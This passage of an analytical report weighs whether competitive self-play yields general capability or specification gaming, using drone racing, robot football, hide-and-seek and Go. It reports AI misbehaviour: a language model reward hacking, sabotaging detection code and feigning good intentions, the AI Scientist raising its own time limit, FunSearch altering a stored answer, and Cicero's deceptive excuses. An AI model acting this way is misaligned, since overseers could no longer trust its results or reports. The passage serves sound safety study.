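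The drone that trained against an opponent, with rewards for gates and laps, was the best racer overall, winning an average of 91 percent of its simulated races against drones trained in the other three ways. Against the drone that trained alone with rewards for progress, it won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Its average was high partly because the drones rewarded for progress could not finish a single lap with obstacles. On the figure of eight, it won only 62 percent of races against the drone that trained alone with the same rewards as it had. Some opponents hit it or flew erratically, in ways it had not met in training.

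##### What happened on the real track

The researchers then flew the policies on real drones without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of both drones, so the experiment tested flying and racing but not vision. On the figure of eight, average speed differed from simulation by 0.76 metres per second for the drone that had trained alone for progress, and by 0.43 for the competitive drone. The competitive drone also crashed and collided less often, although neither had crashed or collided in the simulator.

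This suggests that competition made the policy depend less on the details of the simulator. An opponent that gets in the way forces a drone into many more positions and speeds than flying alone does. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that this works like additional randomisation, but they left that explanation for later work. The speed comparison can't show whether the opponent caused the difference, because the two drones had different rewards as well as different training partners. A drone trained alone with rewards for gates and laps would have separated the two effects.

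The races give weaker evidence, because each pair of drones met only three times on a track. If two drones were equally good and there were no draws, one would still win all three races a quarter of the time. On the complex track, the competitive drone won two races against the one trained alone for progress, and the third ended in a draw after a collision. On the figure-of-eight track, it beat the same opponent again, but the two had equal average results against the whole field.

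One drone, trained in a pair with rewards for progress and overtaking, flew so badly in reality that it lost consistently to its other opponents. Yet all three of its races against the competitive drone ended in draws. The competitive drone crashed twice when it had a clear lead, and once when both drones rushed into the central gate at the start. Nobody had trained the poor drone as an attacker, but it had a similar effect because its behaviour led the better drone into situations that training had not covered. An agent that works in the real world can therefore still fail against unfamiliar opponents.

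##### Tactics that survive the filter

The competitive drone also changed how it flew as the race changed. In simulation, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent had crashed, when it could collect the remaining rewards without taking risks. In one real race, a drone with a narrow lead took a wide line into a gate and forced its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the frame.

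Pasumarti and colleagues correctly describe this as a blocking tactic that nobody had programmed, but it also wins by making another aircraft crash, which the reward did not penalise. Real physics rules out strategies that depend on a faulty simulator, but not those that exploit gaps in the rules, such as the hiders' trap for the seekers.

#### Robot football

Walking robots have passed a similar test, with more help from their designers. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football. The agents first learned in simulation to get up from the ground and to score, then combined these skills while playing against earlier versions of themselves. Compared with a hand-written controller, the agents on real robots walked 181 percent faster, kicked the ball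 34 percent faster and took 63 percent less time to get up.

The researchers randomised the simulated physics and pushed the robots at random during training. They also penalised strain on the knees, because the real knee joints tended to break. A simulated knee never wears out, so without the penalty, training would not discourage straining it. The result shows that skills trained partly through self-play can work on real robots, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from self-play.

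### Whether the habit of exploiting carries over

An agent whose exploit fails on a real robot could still carry over a general tendency to exploit flaws, if it had learned one. Baker and colleagues' five tests did not measure this. The closest evidence comes from a language model trained without an opponent.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward hacking* is another name for specification gaming during training. The researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because a model could cheat at them. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with the code that signals success, so that all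 the tests appeared to pass.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations where it had never been rewarded for doing so. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to seem better intentioned than it was. Standard safety training on chat-style questions improved its behaviour in conversation, but the problems persisted when it carried out tasks on its own.

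The researchers then added one line to the model's instructions during reinforcement learning to tell it that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. This reduced the bad behaviour elsewhere by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases. The model used the same exploit with and without the added line, so the exploit alone can't explain the harm. According to the researchers, the model had learned from its earlier training text to associate cheating with other misconduct, and permission to cheat weakened that association.

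This gives little reason to think that box surfing would make a hide-and-seek agent deceptive in other tasks. That agent started with a random network and never trained on text about cheating, so it had no such association to learn from. Its skills hardly carried over even to building a shelter in another room.

The finding matters more for language models that compete, because training reinforces an exploit most strongly when an agent is losing, and in a language model that could affect behaviour well beyond the game. But MacDiarmid and colleagues did not use competing agents, and they deliberately gave the model knowledge of the exploits and tasks where those exploits worked. To measure what competition adds, researchers would need to train the same model on the same exploitable tasks with and without a rival, then compare its behaviour on other tasks.

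## Capability or gaming: the arguments

In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to show that the same behaviour can be a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its objective, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. The disagreement over box surfing is similar, because surfing was a new way to win that the designers did not intend.

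### What makes a surprise an exploit

Krakovna and colleagues think that whether an agent's surprising solution is welcome depends on how well the designer specified the task. An ingenious agent produces something new and useful if the specification is right, but a flipped block if it is wrong. Most cases lie between the two, and Krakovna and colleagues say that no objective method separates them.

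Their example from the desirable end is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver of DeepMind, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone later helped to win the game, and Go players now consider such moves reasonable. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and the rules of Go define winning completely, so there was no gap between the rules and the designers' goal for the move to exploit.

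Few tasks have such complete rules, and an agent that breaks a designer's assumption can still produce something valuable. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated optical components to find new ways of entangling photons. He thought the resources he gave it would limit the entanglement to 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but it found a design with ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor worked out that the design relied on a real effect, known since the early 1990s, that Krenn had never heard of. His assumption had been wrong, and the result led to new discoveries in quantum optics.

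The table applies four tests to Move 37 and to three surprises from hide-and-seek and its variants. The tests are this report's own, not an established method, and the answers are judgements based on the published descriptions.

| Test | Box surfing | Ramp through the wall | Trapped seekers | Move 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the designer accept it on seeing it? | Partly | No | Yes, with some disappointment | Yes |
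| Would it survive better physics? | No | No | Yes | Yes, because Go has no physics |
| Does it work in reality? | No | No | Yes, if the opponents really can't move | Yes |
| Can the opponent answer it? | Yes, by locking the boxes | No known answer | No known answer | Yes, by ordinary play |

Most people would probably agree on how to classify pushing the ramp through the wall, which fails every test, and Move 37, which passes them all. Surfing is harder to classify because it needs unrealistic physics but led to a new defence. The trap is also hard, since it would work with real robots but no defence against it appeared.

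The tests about physics and reality give the same answers here, but they can differ. For example, the StarCraft agents that left the area where they had control, so that the built-in player fought for them, did not depend on bad physics, but their trick works only inside that software. An opponent's ability to counter a strategy affects whether the competition continues, but it does not show whether the strategy is legitimate, since a chess player who forces checkmate also leaves the opponent with no counter.

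The designer's judgment is the test closest to what people mean by an exploit, but it is also the least stable. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing was exciting to see. Baker and colleagues count it as one of their six stages, but in the same paper they list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. The physicists in Lausanne rejected a way of controlling plasma that worked on the real machine, because they knew it would be bad for the equipment.

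A designer can also misjudge a strategy at first sight. In another 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Experts watching AlphaGo made the opposite mistake when they doubted one of its best moves. To apply the test properly, a designer has to understand how a strategy works, which becomes harder as strategies become more complex.

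### The optimistic argument

OpenAI wrote that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". A few months earlier, Leibo and colleagues had reached a similar view by considering the history of life. Together, their reasoning has four steps:

1. Competition leads agents to complex strategies that nobody planned.
2. Richer worlds and more training lead to more of these strategies, with no obvious limit.
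3. The skills involved are useful outside the game.
4. Competition in a rich enough world is therefore a route to general intelligence.

#### Strategies that nobody planned

Complex behaviour rarely arises by chance, and an agent with a successful strategy has little reason to look for another. Leibo and colleagues argue that competition solves this problem through what they call "exploration by exploitation". When a rival adapts, the agent's old strategy earns less, so the agent moves on to something new by continuing to pursue reward, without needing a separate incentive to experiment.

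Silver makes the related argument that self-play is creative because it builds millions of small discoveries on one another. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries. It then abandoned some for its own versions, which professional players now study.

Wojciech Jaśkowski, the computer scientist who saw no new methods in hide-and-seek, also asked whether its results were surprising after the successes in Dota 2 and StarCraft. Even if they were not, the finding could still be true. A more serious objection is that the designers helped produce the strategies by giving the agents boxes to lock, ramps to climb and a head start. OpenAI can reply that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

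The reply is correct, but it creates a problem for the optimistic reading. Two of the six stages in the best-known evidence for growing complexity, surfing and the defence against it, exist only because agents can exploit a flaw in the environment that lets them push themselves along while off the floor. If the designers had made the movement force work only on the ground, the progression might have ended at four stages, as they originally expected.

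#### More strategies from richer worlds

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex worlds could lead to "open-ended growth in complexity", because rivals keep creating new tasks for each other. In their experiment, agents got further when each training update was based on more play and when the arenas were more varied.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" acknowledges that hide-and-seek will probably stop at six stages, but says that the simulator is easy to extend. Somebody would still have to invent those extensions by hand, which competition was supposed to make unnecessary. Software that generates worlds, such as XLand, does part of this work, though its designers still chose the building blocks.

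Leibo and colleagues raise a further doubt about their own proposal. Competing agents may cycle through the same strategies. Even if they don't, competition alone can't explain why people build inventions on earlier inventions. Other animals face arms races too, but they haven't accumulated technology as humans have. Leibo and colleagues think the difference is humanity's long cultural memory. In their account, a growing population competes harder for resources, which encourages innovation. People copy the innovations that help them survive, so the population grows further. A large population is also less likely to lose a technique when one skilled craftsman dies.

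They leave open how to create such a process in a computer. Archives of old opponents give an agent rivals to beat, which prevents some forgetting, but they do not provide techniques to copy and improve, as a culture does. Some forgetting is harmless, as when AlphaGo Zero dropped corner sequences that presumably proved inferior.

Another obstacle is that the agents needed an enormous amount of experience. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it is because the reward for hiding gives so little guidance on how to build a fort. More efficient algorithms could help, but the indirect reward is also why the strategies are unplanned.

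#### Skills that work elsewhere

Danny Lange, then head of AI at the games company Unity Technologies, was impressed that the hide-and-seek agents had learned to use tools and wondered whether later ones might invent a ladder. Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he could hardly imagine an agent from the earlier work on Dota or Go "jumping out of the game and starting to solve real-world tasks". He thought hide-and-seek was different because its agents learned to use objects around them.

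The transfer tests gave this hope little support, because agents that had built forts for hundreds of millions of episodes gained no advantage in building a shelter. Baker and colleagues still expect more varied worlds to produce more general skills.

The results from XLand make that expectation plausible but don't show that competition was responsible. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether researchers are trying to imitate evolution's ability to fit an animal to one niche or an animal's ability to solve a problem it has never met. Hide-and-seek is good evidence of the first ability but weak evidence of the second. A fort looks like something a person would build, but Mordatch points out that the agents may organise their knowledge quite differently from people.

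#### From skills to general intelligence

Leibo and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On this definition, a single fixed environment limits how intelligent an agent can become, and rivals that keep changing the environment raise that limit. But the agent may not reach the higher limit. It could master each challenge in turn and lose the skill as soon as it stopped being useful. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, lost most of their early ability to keep track of hidden boxes.

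The main reason to think that competition can produce general intelligence is that evolution did so in a world full of rivals. But evolution took billions of years, produced general intelligence in very few species, and involved much more than competition. Leibo and colleagues give cooperation a large role in human history, including in the development of language and of institutions that restrain selfish behaviour.

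Supporters of this view claim less than the four steps might suggest. Leibo and colleagues say only that challenges may become more complex "under certain conditions", and Baker described his agents as "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) covers *open-ended search*, a broader family of methods that aim to keep producing new things instead of stopping at one solution. It names designing artificial general intelligence as the most ambitious goal of such a search, but its subject is how to make the search safe.

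### The safety argument

Krakovna et al. and Dharna et al. draw a different lesson from the same kinds of behaviour. Agents optimise for the rules as programmers implemented them, and stronger agents find more of the gaps between those rules and what people wanted. The specifications of real tasks have gaps too, so more capable agents are more dangerous unless people get better at specifying tasks as quickly as agents get better at solving them.

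#### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

People who play a game respect many unwritten limits because they have common sense and know what games are for. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent is bound only by the limits its designers implement. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, the aim was to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, but designers commonly trained their agents on the game's score. Many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance and killed monsters.

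Such an agent arguably isn't cheating, because nobody told it the rule, and this is a good reason not to blame it. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute gaming to the specification and not to the learning algorithm. But the safety argument does not depend on blame, because a controller that damages a fusion reactor does the same harm whether or not anyone told it to spare the magnets.

The objection is also weaker for systems built on language models, which can read their instructions. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that carries out machine-learning research, had a two-hour limit on each experiment. When one experiment took too long, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The system could read the code that set the limit, though its edit doesn't prove that it understood the limit as a rule.

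#### Whether stronger agents find more gaps

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a slight error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one may come closer to what the designer wanted. The NetHack agent that ate a hallucinogenic mould fits this pattern, because earlier algorithms had never found that trick.

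A case from Minecraft supports the opposite view. OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing the game, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the window at the right moment made the item appear without being crafted. The agent received the reward even though the item was useless. As a result, it never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. Another version, which had extra training on the opening minutes of human games, when players make basic tools, avoided this problem.

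Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows how to craft properly can earn much larger rewards, which the glitch does not lead to. Greater skill can therefore make an exploit less attractive as well as easier to find. An agent will settle on an exploit only if it earns more reward than the agent is able to get from the intended solution. This weakens the claim that stronger agents always game more. It also suggests making the intended solution easier to learn, as well as blocking the shortcut.

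#### Whether real physics closes the gaps

Nobody can surf a box across a real floor by pushing against nothing, which is one reason to think simulator exploits are irrelevant to the real world. The drone races partly support this view, because flying real aircraft rules out any strategy that needs faulty physics.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that a simulator bug is only one kind of false assumption about the world, and they call the underlying problem a "failure of abstraction". Designers usually make such assumptions because they never thought of the detail they left out.

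An agent in a closed simulator usually can't alter its own reward, but an agent in the real world may be able to, because its reward exists somewhere physical, such as in a computer's memory or in people's opinions. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference *reward tampering*. They imagine a traffic system that scores well by satisfying drivers. It could raise its score by giving better directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach, and there is no sharp line between helping people and changing what they want.

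Real physics removes one class of exploits but leaves others open, and the individual cases on record can't show how common those others are.

#### Whether designers can patch the gaps

Designers have fixed most of the exploits they reported, often easily. The researchers with the robot hand added visual cues that helped people judge depth. Peter Whidden, who rewarded an agent in a Pokémon game for seeing new images, found it standing in the first town in front of moving water and flowers. He raised the amount by which an image had to differ to count as new, and the agent began to explore.

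Patching works well when a failure is easy to see, does little damage and can be reversed. It is less reassuring when a single failure could destroy equipment, or when the agent's behaviour looks correct, because a patch fixes only a flaw that somebody has noticed. Hide-and-seek agents went on to exploit the simulated physics after the designers had fenced in the arena, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining an agent after each exploit is discovered can't reliably prevent the next one. They recommend that designers continue to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

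People can't inspect everything that large numbers of agents do, so Dharna and colleagues expect some of the checking to be automatic. But automatic checkers can have flaws too. A system called Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. Some of the prompts it found instead exploited weaknesses in the second model that judged the answers.

#### From gaps to danger

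Gaming is not always dangerous, because the harm depends on what the agent can affect. A boat that circles a lagoon in a video game hurts nobody. More capable systems might also understand better what people mean, but Dharna and colleagues report that models trained on huge amounts of human text still exploit their objectives, sometimes in more sophisticated ways. Their examples show that understanding human language is not enough to prevent gaming, but don't measure whether it reduces it.

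The safety argument is therefore strongest when it claims only that danger grows if agents gain ability and access faster than people improve specifications and checks. Box surfing illustrates how such a gap can arise, but it provides no estimate of either rate.

### One process behind both

The mechanism is the same in both arguments. Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". Insights and loopholes both earn reward, and training reinforces them in the same way.

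FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, showed both capability and gaming. It uses a language model to write and modify short programs, and an automatic evaluator to score the results. Researchers applied it to the *cap set* problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. FunSearch contributed to the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of such sets. According to Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, the system also found the correct answer to a task in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

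The cap sets were convincing because mathematicians could check for themselves that no three points were in a line, however the program had chosen them. Researchers could also analyze Krenn's ten-dimensional design independently. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the score showed only who had won, and the researchers had to watch the games to learn how. A surprising result is much safer to accept when someone can verify what it achieves separately from the reward that produced it.

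Designers could try to prevent bad surprises by allowing only familiar strategies, but that would also exclude Move 37. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether people can control the creativity of open-ended systems productively and predictably. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that the creativity of such systems comes with some loss of control. Constraints that suit a system early on may stop working as it changes, so people have to keep updating them.

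Dharna and colleagues go further and question whether better objectives can ever be enough. They draw on *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, in which Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps towards a great discovery rarely look like progress at the time. If so, a strict objective can discourage exploration as well as encourage gaming. This is a reason to guide a search with more than a score, but Dharna and colleagues leave open how to build an agent that follows the intent of a task.

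### What rivals add

Competition can preserve the incentive to exploit a flaw even as agents improve. In Minecraft, an agent no longer had a reason to use the glitch once it could earn more by playing properly. Suppose a glitch earns 1 point, while proper play earns a beginner nothing and an expert 10 points. Only the beginner has a reason to use the glitch. Now suppose two equal opponents play a zero-sum game in which a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If both improve together, proper play still earns each of them 0 on average. A glitch that always wins earns +1, so it keeps the same advantage at every skill level until the opponent learns to counter it or the designer fixes it.

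Agents can also exploit their rivals. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when only $100 was at stake. The professionals struggled to decide whether it was bluffing, and many later adopted the tactic. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong enough system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game.

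In the board game Diplomacy, players make alliances and often betray them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls a match against a program called Diplodocus in a version without spoken or written messages. The program repeatedly made moves only to support his units, then launched a crippling attack once he had begun to cooperate and left himself exposed. A related program, Cicero, could send messages, and its designers had tried to keep them consistent with its plans. When an honest reply would have hurt its position, Cicero sometimes sent nothing and later apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, a phrase it had probably picked up from human games.

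These tactics are legitimate in Diplomacy, and by the four tests they look more like Move 37 than like a ramp going through a wall. They need no faulty physics, they work on real people, and opponents can learn to resist them. But they would be harmful in most dealings outside a game. An agent can therefore learn undesirable behavior from a competition that has no flaws, because misleading others is a good way to win.

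Leibo and colleagues mention a theory that human intelligence evolved largely because people needed to manipulate others in their group, which then favoured still cleverer manipulators. If that theory is right and competing agents develop similarly, the process that makes them more intelligent would also make them better at manipulation, which is a problem for the optimistic argument in particular. Leibo and colleagues balance this theory with the pressure to cooperate, since more cooperative groups can outcompete less cooperative ones.

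A group can protect cooperation by appointing some members to punish those who exploit the rest, but each member would prefer somebody else to take on that burden. Leibo and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" property, because solving one conflict of interest creates another at a higher level. If a system depends on reputation, for instance, members gain by faking a good one. Designers who use some agents to supervise others may face the same difficulty, since a supervisor with its own reward can also gain by only appearing to do its job.
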